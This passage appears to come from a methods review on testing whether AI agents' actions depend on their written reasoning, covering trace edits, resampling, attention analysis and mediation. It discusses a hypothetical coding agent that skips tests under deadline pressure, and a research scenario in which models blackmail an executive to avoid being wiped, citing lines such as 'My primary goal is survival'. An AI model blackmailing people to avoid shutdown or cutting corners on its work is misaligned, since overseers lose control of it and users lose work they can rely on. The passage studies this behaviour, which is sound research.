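To rule out that the agent simply copied the last direction it read, Lin and colleagues let it write its own trace for each image, inverted the direction words and had it decide again. The score fell to 16.80%, and they conclude that the agent follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does more than match words. But the inversion also changed the sentence that states the decision, so an agent that ignored the analysis and copied that decision would behave the same way. In their example, the edited trace still mentions a left-turn sign for the lift hall, but its conclusion reads "the navigation decision is to turn right".

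The experiment therefore shows that the action depends on the stated decision, but not whether it depends on the preceding analysis. To test the analysis, an experimenter could invert the description of the sign, delete the stated decision and let the agent write a new decision. The distinction mattered for Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system agent, which often followed a transplanted trace but almost never followed an edit to the facts alone.

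Within one system, some actions can depend on the text much more than others. Lin and colleagues also trained the driving model to plan a path as a series of points on the road. The fixed trace increased the average error of those points from 1.83 to only 2.00 metres. The inverted traces increased it to 1.88 metres, although some of them had no direction words to invert. The path therefore seems to have depended mostly on the image, even though the choice of a turn depended heavily on the text.

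An agent that resists the inserted reasoning is harder to interpret. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between an expert's action and a plausible alternative in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rewarded it for picking the expert's action, whatever reasoning it gave. They tested the original and trained models on 400 new pairs of actions. Each model chose after reasoning freely, with no reasoning, and after a plausible argument for the wrong action. The researchers inserted this argument as if the model had written it, and the model could then only name its choice.

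| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100%, so some outputs must have matched neither action.

The rate of following fell from 81.75% to 28.25%, which could mean that training made the model a better judge of actions or less reliant on written reasoning. Better judgement is very likely part of the explanation. The original model did no better than chance on its own, so it had little basis for rejecting the argument. The trained model was right about four times in five before it had written anything.

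A rough calculation suggests that reliance fell as well. If every error without reasoning was a choice of the wrong action, the inserted argument multiplied the odds of that choice by about 31 in the original model and 2.3 in the trained one. If the trained model's odds of choosing the wrong action without the argument had been the same for every pair, and the argument had multiplied them by as much as in the original model, the trained model would have followed the argument 88% of the time.

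However, the calculation does not hold if the trained model was much more confident about some pairs than others. Suppose that, with no reasoning, it gave the wrong action a probability of 0.1% on four-fifths of the pairs and 96% on the rest, which averages to its actual error rate. Multiplying the odds by 31 would raise the 0.1% only to 3%, and the model would follow the argument on about 22% of all pairs. Better judgement alone could then explain the whole fall.

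The published percentages don't show which of these explanations is right. A test would have to record the probability of each action before and after the argument for each pair, then compare the two models on pairs where they were equally undecided. The trained model still seems to use its own written reasoning, since its accuracy dropped by 5.75 percentage points, a net loss of 23 pairs, when it had to choose without reasoning.

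Lin and colleagues provide a clearer case of an agent relying less on its reasoning. They trained another version of the driving agent on data in which half the examples gave the decision before the reasoning. When this version reasoned first, it scored 71.71% on navigation, almost the same as the ordinary agent. But replacing its reasoning with padding of equal length lowered the log probability of the correct decision by only 0.31 on average, compared with 1.81 for the ordinary agent. With natural logarithms, this means the correct decision became about 1.4 times less likely, compared with six times for the ordinary agent. Better judgement is a poor explanation for the smaller drop, because accuracy barely changed.

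### Damage to the form of the trace

An edit may also change the action only because the trace no longer looks like normal reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning turned on, the model, Qwen3-8B, spoke in 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 98.9% with reasoning turned off. Any edit that disrupts the model's usual reasoning is therefore likely to make it speak, whatever the deleted sentences were about.

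When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, the decision changed in 27.7% of cases. Neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3% of decisions, nearly always towards speaking. Mendi and Bent conclude that raw truncation overstates how much decisions depend on the reasoning's content, because breaking the format pushes the model towards speaking by itself. They estimate the content's contribution as the difference between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points. On this interpretation, the first half of the real reasoning keeps the model closer to its original decision than filler does.

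That reading works only if the filler replaced the whole trace. Mendi and Bent say it did in one place, but elsewhere they say it replaced just the removed half. If the first half was present in both conditions, the gap can't measure what the first half contributed. It would show only that filler disrupts the model more than stopping early does.

Even if the filler did replace everything, the comparison doesn't show how much of the 27.7% is due to content and how much to format. A control that disturbs only the format, such as the complete reasoning followed by filler, would help. Their warning about truncation is still sensible, given how differently the model behaves without reasoning, but the size of the overstatement is unknown. It would matter especially to anyone who trained a model to score well on such a test.

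Before editing the coding agent's trace, an experimenter should likewise find out what the agent does with no reasoning at all. If it commits code without testing when it has no reasoning, almost any edit that breaks the trace could make it skip tests more often, and the deleted sentence would seem to have been what made the agent test.

### Steps that other steps make redundant

Filler and truncation can exaggerate dependence, but changing one sentence at a time can hide it. If an agent has worked out the same thing in two sentences, removing either one may leave its action unchanged. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step with the earlier reasoning both intact and altered.

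They begin with the answer that the model gives after its full reasoning, which they write as y\*. To test a step, they cut off everything after it, append the words "The final result is" and read off the probability of y\*. They then do the same with an altered version of the step, in which they have shifted the numbers by small random amounts. The difference between the probabilities is an average treatment effect, a term that researchers also use for the average difference a treatment makes in a medical trial:

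ATE(c) = P(y\* | C = c, do(X = 1)) − P(y\* | C = c, do(X = 0))

Here X is 1 for the original step and 0 for the altered one. C is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if the researchers have altered the numbers in those as well. ATE(1) measures whether the model needs the step when it has all its earlier work. ATE(0) measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier work is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues average the sizes of the two effects, ignoring their signs, to get what they call the True-Thinking Score:

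TTS = ½ × (|ATE(1)| + |ATE(0)|)

Consider an agent that orders office supplies. It works out that 12 boxes at £40 each cost £480, then writes a check: "12 times 40 is 480, so the total is £480." With invented numbers, the probability that it gives £480 as the total might be:

| Earlier calculation | Check intact | Check altered | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
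| Altered | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The agent does use the check, but the first calculation usually makes it unnecessary. Altering only the check has an effect of three percentage points, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the agent doesn't use it. When the first calculation is also altered, the check makes a difference of 40 points. The check's score is the average of the two effects, ½ × (0.03 + 0.40) = 0.215.

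Zhao and colleagues found that many steps had almost no effect in either condition. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers call these low-scoring steps decorative. The ranking seems meaningful, because Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had it answer from the rest. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly.

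The word "decorative" may still be too strong for some of these steps, because the method makes the model answer immediately after the step. Early in a solution, the model may not know the answer, so the probability of y\* could be close to zero with either version of the step. A step that set up the whole solution would then score close to zero, because the test cuts off the later steps through which it affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, but this limitation could produce that pattern even if early steps mattered just as much. They acknowledge that the method may miss some causal pathways and that they focused on mathematics.

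Scores based on probabilities can also fail on agents' decisions when the model is almost certain of its decision regardless of whether the reasoning is present, absent or corrupted. Mendi and Bent report that this made such scores useless in their conversation task, so they had to count changed decisions instead.

### When the agent corrects the edit

An agent may also keep its original action because it noticed and corrected the edit. This possibility undermines the main result of Khanzadeh's audit, which inverted the first reasoning step and regenerated the rest. Khanzadeh counts a faithfulness violation whenever the final answer stays essentially the same. The violation rates were 92% and 96% in the two factual domains, general knowledge and science, and 20% in mathematical logic.

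Suppose someone asks an agent which planet is the largest, and its first step is "Jupiter is the largest planet". The experimenter changes this to "Jupiter is not the largest planet". The agent continues, "That's wrong, Jupiter has more than twice the mass of all the other planets together", and answers "Jupiter". The audit counts this as a violation, even though the agent rejected the false statement in writing and gave the answer that its correction supports. The agent would have passed if it had accepted the false statement and answered "Saturn", so a model can improve its score by accepting false statements more often.

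An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the inversion had no total effect, and the answer may still depend entirely on the written correction. The first step is also especially easy to correct, because it often restates the question or a well-known fact, and the agent can still see the original question.

The low violation rate in mathematical logic has at least two possible explanations. The agent may need its written steps to solve those problems, or it may find a false premise harder to recognise when it has no remembered fact to compare it with. Either would lead to more changed answers, so the violation rate can't distinguish between them.

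The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Khanzadeh mentions 500 queries when describing the experiment but bases the discussion of the results on 30 traces. If each domain's rate is a simple share of its traces, the three rates can't all come from those 30. A share that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces, 92% at least 12, and 20% at least five, which makes 40 in total. It is hard to give much weight to the differences between domains without knowing how many traces each rate covers.

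*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) treats the same behaviour as a strength. The researchers interrupted several open-weight models at fixed points in their reasoning on maths, science and logic problems, and applied seven kinds of edit, from harmless rewording to deliberate errors. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

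Many of the edits led the models to write expressions of doubt, which seemed to help them recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning made these expressions rarer and also lowered accuracy. This is some evidence that the written doubt matters, although paraphrasing changes other features of the text too. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long. But a long correction doesn't prove that the answer depended on it, because the model might have already settled on its answer before writing the correction.

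Liu and colleagues let the model name only its choice after the wrong argument, so when their trained model resisted the argument, it did so without writing an objection. But this design can't show whether the model would normally have relied on a written objection.

To find out, an experimenter would have to edit the correction too. Suppose an audit like Khanzadeh's covered 100 questions, using greedy decoding to remove chance, and the answer stayed the same on 77 of them after the first step was inverted. Suppose the agent wrote a correction on 60 of those 77. The experimenter could restore each of the 60 runs, delete the correction, keep the false first step and make the agent answer before it could write another correction. If 50 of the answers then changed, those 50 had depended on the correction. The other ten, and the 17 that had no correction, would fit Khanzadeh's conclusion that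 the answer came from what the model already knew. The violation rate would still be 77%, but the reasoning would have been inessential in at most 27% of the runs.

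## Resampling the reasoning from a chosen step

Most of the edits described so far put words into the trace that the model might never have written. An experimenter can avoid this by letting the model write the replacement. To test "time is short", the experimenter restores the run to just before that sentence and samples many complete continuations, called rollouts, in which the model writes a new sentence and carries on until it acts. The experimenter also samples a second batch of rollouts starting just after the original sentence. Comparing how often the agent skips the tests in the two batches gives a total effect of the sentence.

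### Why the comparison is a randomised experiment

Comparing logs is as good as running an experiment when the runs share the same text up to some point, because the sampler then picks the next sentence at random. Ordinary use almost never produces such runs, but an experimenter can produce as many as the budget allows by resampling.

The rollouts that start before the sentence contain many different replacements. If H is everything in the context before step i, and D is the set of replacements the experimenter wants to compare with, their action rate is

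P(A | Sᵢ in D, H) = Σₜ P(A | do(Sᵢ = t), H) × P(t | H) / P(D | H),

where t runs over the sentences in D. The comparison is with a mixture of the thoughts the agent might otherwise have had, in the proportions in which it would have had them. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent skipped the tests 41% of the time after "the test suite takes a minute" and 32% of the time after "there is plenty of time". If it would write the first in 70% of the alternative rollouts and the second in 30%, the comparison rate is 38%.

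The analyst must leave out the original run, because the experimenter usually chose it for the action it ended in.

The most tempting mistake is to filter the rollouts by what the model wrote later. Sorting them by the sentence at the chosen point is fine, because that sentence was sampled at random, but sorting them by later text undoes the randomisation. Suppose the original sentence, "time is short", has no effect. Whatever the agent writes at that point, it later decides to hurry in half of the rollouts. When it decides to hurry, it skips the tests 90% of the time and mentions the deadline 80% of the time. Otherwise, it skips the tests 10% of the time and mentions the deadline 20% of the time. Mentioning the deadline has no effect either. The agent therefore skips the tests in 50% of rollouts, with or without the original sentence.

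Suppose an analyst wants to know what the agent does without any time pressure, and so keeps only the replacement rollouts that never mention the deadline. The agent decided to hurry in 20% of these, so it skipped the tests in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of them. It skipped the tests in 50% of the rollouts with the sentence, so the sentence appears to add 24 percentage points even though it has no effect.

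### Scoring every sentence in a trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned resampling into a procedure for ranking all the sentences in a reasoning trace. For each sentence Sᵢ, it works like this:

1. Run 100 rollouts from just before Sᵢ. Each begins with a new sentence Tᵢ and ends in an answer.
2. Run 100 rollouts from just after Sᵢ. These also serve as step 1 for the next sentence.
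3. From the first batch, keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ.
4. Measure how far apart the two batches' answers are.

For step 3, a small language model converts each sentence to a vector, and the researchers compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data. For step 4 they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

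D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

Writing A′ for the answer after a replacement, A for the answer after the original, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ for "differs in meaning", they define

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

The filter depends only on the sentence just sampled, so it leaves the randomisation intact. Without the filter, the score would mostly measure how predictable a sentence is. Suppose the agent skips the tests 62% of the time after "time is short" and 48% of the time after a different thought, but 80 of the 100 replacements are paraphrases such as "there isn't much time". The unfiltered rate is then 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 48% = 59%, so the measured effect is about 3 points instead of 14.

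In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) prefer the unfiltered comparison. They score a step by its advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much the step raises the probability of an outcome above the model's average from the point just before it. A logically necessary step can have no advantage if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Advantage is useful for finding when the outcome became likely, but a supervisor asking whether the action depended on a thought needs the filtered comparison, because the action may depend heavily on a thought the agent was almost certain to have.

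The filter also leaves fewer rollouts to compare. If 80 of 100 replacements are paraphrases, only 20 rollouts remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about 10 remain. Similarity is also a crude test of meaning. The vectors for "I will run the tests" and "I will not run the tests" are often close, so the filter can discard the alternative that matters most.

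### Why plans outrank calculations

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the answer never changed, resampling couldn't reveal an effect on it. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences each. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or recalling a fact. The researchers left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

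They also scored the sentences with the older method of stopping the model after each one and making it answer immediately. That method gave the highest scores to calculations. Resampling scored calculations low and gave the highest scores to sentences that plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier idea. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

The two rankings differ because only resampling lets the model keep reasoning before it answers. When the model must answer at once, it can't carry out a plan, so a sentence that only proposes one barely changes the answer. The answer changes when the reasoning already includes the result. With resampling, the model usually redoes a calculation that the experimenter removed, because the plan is still there. If the experimenter removes the plan, the model may calculate something else.

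One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of rollouts that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12. Then the model wrote that it could instead convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there, and the share rose sharply. That sentence contains no arithmetic and no hint of the answer, so forcing an immediate answer did not reveal its importance.

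The same limitation applies to the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues found. A plan may have made the final answer nearly inevitable many steps before the model could state it confidently.

Calculations can also rank high under resampling. Du and colleagues resampled traces from a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found that calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps that most often mattered when the model reasoned at length and got the right answer. They split traces into paragraphs, scored each paragraph by advantage and used different problems, so several things could explain the disagreement. For example, a small model may make more arithmetic errors, in which case its plan would do less to determine a calculation's result.

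### Attention as a cheaper guide

Resampling a whole trace takes a lot of compute, so Bogdan and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of which sentences matter. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights on earlier text. The researchers averaged each head's weights between pairs of sentences, ignored pairs fewer than four sentences apart, and looked for heads whose weight was concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" tended to put their weight on the same sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks.

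The researchers compared the attention each sentence got from receiver heads with resampling results, which measured how much the sentence changed the chance that the model would write particular later ones. In one trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to decide to recheck every step. Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. Even this correlation is harder to interpret because a sentence late in the trace shares attention with more earlier sentences.

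Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads gave somewhat better evidence that receiver heads contribute to its accuracy. Accuracy on a set of 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when the researchers switched off the heads that concentrate their attention most, and to 37% when they switched off mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the accuracies were much closer, at 49% and 53% respectively.

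In another experiment, Bogdan and colleagues left the trace unchanged but blocked all later text from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This intervention is meant to estimate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling gives the total effect. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20 across all pairs and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is still too weak for either measure to replace the other. Blocking attention also makes the model process text with one sentence masked out, which it never did in training. Attention scores are most useful for choosing which sentences to resample.

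### How many rollouts a test needs

Suppose the coding agent skips the tests in 62 of 100 rollouts that keep "time is short" and in 48 of 100 that replace it with a different thought. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0 to 28 points, so the sentence may have had almost no effect or a very large one. If the true effect were 14 points, an experiment of this size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Narrowing the margin of error from 14 points to 5 would require about 750 rollouts in each arm.

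Du and colleagues similarly calculate the smallest effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. When the underlying rate is near 50%, that effect is about 28 percentage points with 50 rollouts per arm. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 392 rollouts per arm.

Testing every sentence in a trace produces false alarms. If none of 150 sentences has any effect, testing each at the 5% level will still flag seven or eight on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 rollouts per arm, a sentence would then be flagged only if the arms differed by about 25 percentage points or more, so the tests would miss most real effects.

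Du and colleagues get around this by pooling neighbouring steps. They estimate the probability of the model's final answer from 50 rollouts at every step, then look for places where the probability jumps from one stable level to another. If the probability is stable for 25 steps, all 1,250 rollouts from those steps are used to estimate its level. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that the jump there exceeds 10 percentage points and can locate it at that single step.

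In simulated traces with one 20-point jump, this method found the right step about 75% of the time, compared with about 40% for separate tests. In simulated traces with no jump, it flagged a step in fewer than four out of 10,000, while separate tests did so in 14% to 25%. Its weakness is that when the simulated probability climbed evenly over five or ten steps, the method usually attributed the rise to just one of them. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs are fairly uncommon in their real data, where a rough test flagged 2% to 13% of traces.

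Consequential steps were rare and hard to spot by reading. They made up about 2% of all steps in Qwen3-1.7B's traces without extended reasoning. In one geometry solution by a reasoning model, two steps begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest looking for an error. The first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to find consequential steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with a right answer.

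KL scores are almost always above zero even when both arms have the same distribution, because two batches of rollouts will almost never have identical counts and any mismatch makes the estimate positive. With k possible outcomes, n rollouts per arm and no real difference, the expected score is about (k − 1)/n. For two outcomes and 100 rollouts per arm, that is 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the 62-against-48 result (using natural logarithms). For a maths problem with 10 plausible answers, it is about 0.09. An analyst can estimate this chance level directly by shuffling the rollouts between the two arms many times and recomputing the score. If an answer occurs in the other arm but never among the rollouts that keep the sentence, the formula gives infinity unless the analyst adds a small count to every outcome.

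Du and colleagues object that KL also doesn't show the direction of a change and can be high because of irrelevant changes. If "time is short" affected only whether the agent ran the quick tests or the full suite, the KL score could be high even though the rate of skipping stayed the same. For a single action of interest, the difference in rates is easier to interpret.

Scoring a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 rollouts at 100 per sentence, or 108,000 at 750 per sentence. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if a rollout averages half that length, the 14,400 rollouts use roughly 30 million tokens. For an agent, each rollout also needs its own copy of the files and tools. Choosing one or two sentences in advance and resampling only those takes far fewer rollouts.

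### Self-preservation and blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to decisions. In one test, a model screening CVs answered no 99% of the time after writing "Therefore, the answer is no", but the sentence's causal effect was minuscule. The main experiment tested whether a more worrying kind of sentence also has little causal effect.

The experiment used a scenario designed by researchers at Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an AI system at a fictional consulting firm, and reads the company's email at 4:53 pm. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only the technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can stop it, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed Kyle to save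 itself.

Macar and colleagues tested four models with public weights: Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function. The score from *Thought Anchors* was roughly equal for every type of sentence.

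Macar and colleagues suspected the models were restating the removed ideas in new words. If the experimenter replaces "time is short" and the agent writes "with the release so close" five sentences later, the experiment compares having the thought early with having it late.

Resilience measures how hard an idea is to remove from the reasoning. To calculate it, researchers resample from the sentence that expresses the idea and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample from there and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Self-preservation statements had the lowest scores in all four models tested, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

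The researchers then compared the models' responses when the original sentence was present with their responses when its idea never appeared in the rest of the trace. For self-preservation statements, the KL divergence between the two sets of responses was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about exposing the affair, scored higher. If there were only two outcomes, each occurring about half the time, the self-preservation scores would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points. They are also below the 0.01 that chance alone should produce with two outcomes and 100 rollouts an arm. Scores could be that low if almost every rollout ended the same way, or if the researchers pooled rollouts or smoothed the counts. Whatever the reason, the self-preservation scores give no sign of an effect.

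How much to trust this measure depends on how the researchers obtained the rollouts without the idea. Their formula keeps only rollouts in which no similar sentence appears at or after the chosen point, so it filters on later text. According to the results caption, the scores come from the repeated resampling procedure, but the pseudocode in the appendix only counts rounds and does not show how the final rollouts enter the score.

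Repeated resampling could avoid the bias. In the earlier example, the experimenter would cut each rollout just before the agent mentioned the deadline and resample from there until the agent wrote something else. The decision to hurry would remain in the text, so the agent would still skip the tests in 50% of rollouts and the false effect would vanish. But the experimenter would have to follow every rollout to its end, because discarding those in which the idea kept returning would reintroduce the selection bias.

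If Macar and colleagues did select rollouts, the result for self-preservation is probably still sound. Rollouts in which survival never comes up again are probably less likely to end in blackmail for other reasons, so selecting them should have made the self-preservation sentences look more influential than they are. The score was still close to zero, although a real effect in the other direction could have cancelled the bias. The result for planning is less secure. A rollout that never again contains a plan to threaten Kyle is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such rollouts would give planning a high score even if the original sentence had no influence.

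Another of their experiments supports the result for self-preservation without relying on this measure. Inserting self-preservation statements at various points in the reasoning hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation occurs in current models. They studied the models' written text, which may not match the models' internal states, and they concentrated on particular prompts. Removing "My primary goal is survival" also leaves the emails about the wipe in the context. A model could still act to prevent its shutdown without writing that down, just as the coding agent could respond to the user's deadline without writing "time is short". The experiments are therefore evidence that the written statements don't cause blackmail, but only weak evidence against a self-preservation motive.

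### Sentences the model could have written

The same researchers tested whether it matters where the replacement sentence comes from. They tried to deter models from blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered the consequences or suggested another approach. For off-policy edits, they used sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from a different run of the same model. For on-policy edits, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

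Most of the off-policy edits had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy edits had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In conference slides on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain that a foreign sentence triggers error correction, so the model ignores it or writes over it. If they are right, an experimenter who finds that a handwritten contradiction leaves the action unchanged may have learned only that the agent disregarded the sentence.

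The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion. They classified whether the model carried on as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the middle category and adds results from a similar test on maths problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Maths: no effect / new plan |
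|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the two decision scenarios, the models ignored resampled sentences least often. But in the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences led to a new plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, so these local changes can't explain the whole gap in final behaviour. In maths the order reversed, and the models ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

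The comparison also doesn't separate who wrote a sentence from how relevant it was. One of the resampled sentences was "However, that's speculative", which the model wrote about its own idea that Kyle's mistress might have his passcode. It then dropped that idea and considered writing to the board. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which doesn't challenge any particular idea. The resampled sentence may have worked better because it was a more relevant objection, rather than because the model had written it.

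Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities so that it could write insertions in wording to which the model assigned high probability. These insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences, which suggests that likely wording isn't enough to match the effect of resampling. A fairer test would compare a resampled objection to the specific plan under discussion with one written by a person who had been given the trace.

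## Separating effects that pass through the written reasoning from those that do not

The blackmail experiments did not show whether the models responded to the shutdown emails without writing that down. Similarly, the user's deadline may have led the coding agent to write reasoning that favoured skipping the tests, or it may have affected the agent's action regardless of what the agent wrote. In causal inference, mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and how much does not. Here the mediator is the written reasoning.

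### Swapping the reasoning between two prompts

The experimenter prepares two prompts that differ only in whether the user mentions the deadline, runs the agent many times on each, and cuts every trace off just before the action. The experimenter then pastes traces from each prompt into both prompts and makes the agent act without writing anything more. With a new set of invented numbers, the agent might skip the tests at these rates:

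| | Reasoning from runs without the deadline | Reasoning from runs with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the deadline | 20% | 50% |
| Prompt with the deadline | 25% | 60% |

Let p(d, r) be the probability of skipping. Here d is 1 if the prompt mentions the deadline and 0 if not, and r is 1 if the reasoning comes from runs with the deadline and 0 if not. Then

Total effect = p(1, 1) − p(0, 0) = 60 − 20 = 40 points

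Natural indirect effect = p(0, 1) − p(0, 0) = 50 − 20 = 30 points

Natural direct effect = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0) = 25 − 20 = 5 points

Interaction = 40 − 30 − 5 = 5 points

The indirect effect is how much the agent's action changes when it gets the hurried reasoning but the prompt has no deadline. The direct effect is how much the action changes when the prompt has the deadline but the agent gets the reasoning it would have written without it. These effects are called "natural" because the reasoning varies from run to run as it normally would, instead of being one text that the experimenter chose. The interaction is the extra effect of having both the deadline and the hurried reasoning, perhaps because "time is short" is more convincing when the prompt also includes a deadline.

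Researchers differ on whether to count the interaction as part of the indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) includes it, defining the natural indirect effect as p(1, 1) − p(1, 0), which is 35 points here. The reasoning therefore carries 87.5% of the effect if the interaction is counted and 75% if it is not, so a published "percentage mediated" means little without its formula.

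The 30 points are also the effect of the whole trace, including any plan to skip the tests. Identifying which sentence is responsible requires resampling. "Direct" means only that the effect didn't pass through the trace's wording. The deadline can still change the model's activations while it processes the pasted trace, and any effect this has on the action counts as direct.

Small direct effects take many runs to detect. With 100 runs in each cell and a separate trace for each run, the estimate of the 5-point direct effect has a standard error of about 6 points. The experimenter would need about 560 runs per cell for the direct effect to be twice its standard error, and about 1,340 per cell for the interaction to be twice its own.

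### What an experiment guarantees and a regression does not

Mediation analysis is controversial in medicine and social science because nobody can observe two of the four combinations it compares. Steen and Vansteelandt give the example of a trial that tested whether workshops reduced depression among job seekers. It invited 1,249 people to the workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. To find out how much of the benefit came through getting a job, a researcher would need to know how people who attended the workshops would have felt with the employment status they would have had if sent the booklet instead. Nobody experiences that combination, so the researcher must make an untestable assumption about it.

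An experimenter can create the corresponding combination for an agent by pasting in text. The rate in each cell is then

p(d, r) = Σₜ P(skip | prompt d, trace t) × P(trace t | prompt r),

where t runs over all the traces the agent might write. The experimenter can sample from both distributions on the right. Steen and Vansteelandt list the conditions under which this formula is valid, and for a single task they all hold by construction:

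- Nothing influences both the deadline and the agent's behaviour, because the experimenter decides which prompt mentions the deadline.
- Nothing hidden influences both the trace the agent is given and its action, because the experimenter decides which trace to paste.
- The chance events that shape the trace are independent of those that shape the action, because the sampler makes fresh random draws. This is the assumption that no study of job seekers can check, and here it follows from how the software works.
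- No common cause of the trace and the action varies in an unknown way with the deadline. The workshops may have raised people's confidence, which could affect both their chance of a job and their mood, and that would ruin the analysis. A model's internal state after reading the prompt plays a similar role, but it is a fixed function of the prompt, so it adds no unknown variation.

These guarantees hold only if the experimenter swaps traces within a task and then averages over tasks. Pasting "the change is trivial" from a spelling fix into a task about payment code would measure a different effect. If the agent calls tools between reading the deadline and acting, the tool results must either count as part of the trace or stay the same in every cell.

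The mixed cells can still have the usual weakness of off-policy edits, since a trace containing "the user needs this in ten minutes" looks odd after a prompt with no deadline. Using only traces that never mention the deadline avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to those traces.

A regression on ordinary logs lacks most of these protections. An analyst typically predicts the action from the deadline, then adds whether "time is short" appears and checks how much the deadline's coefficient shrinks. Even if the deadlines were randomly assigned, the sentence was not, so earlier parts of the trace can still confound the relationship between the sentence and the action.

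### Early measurements on language models

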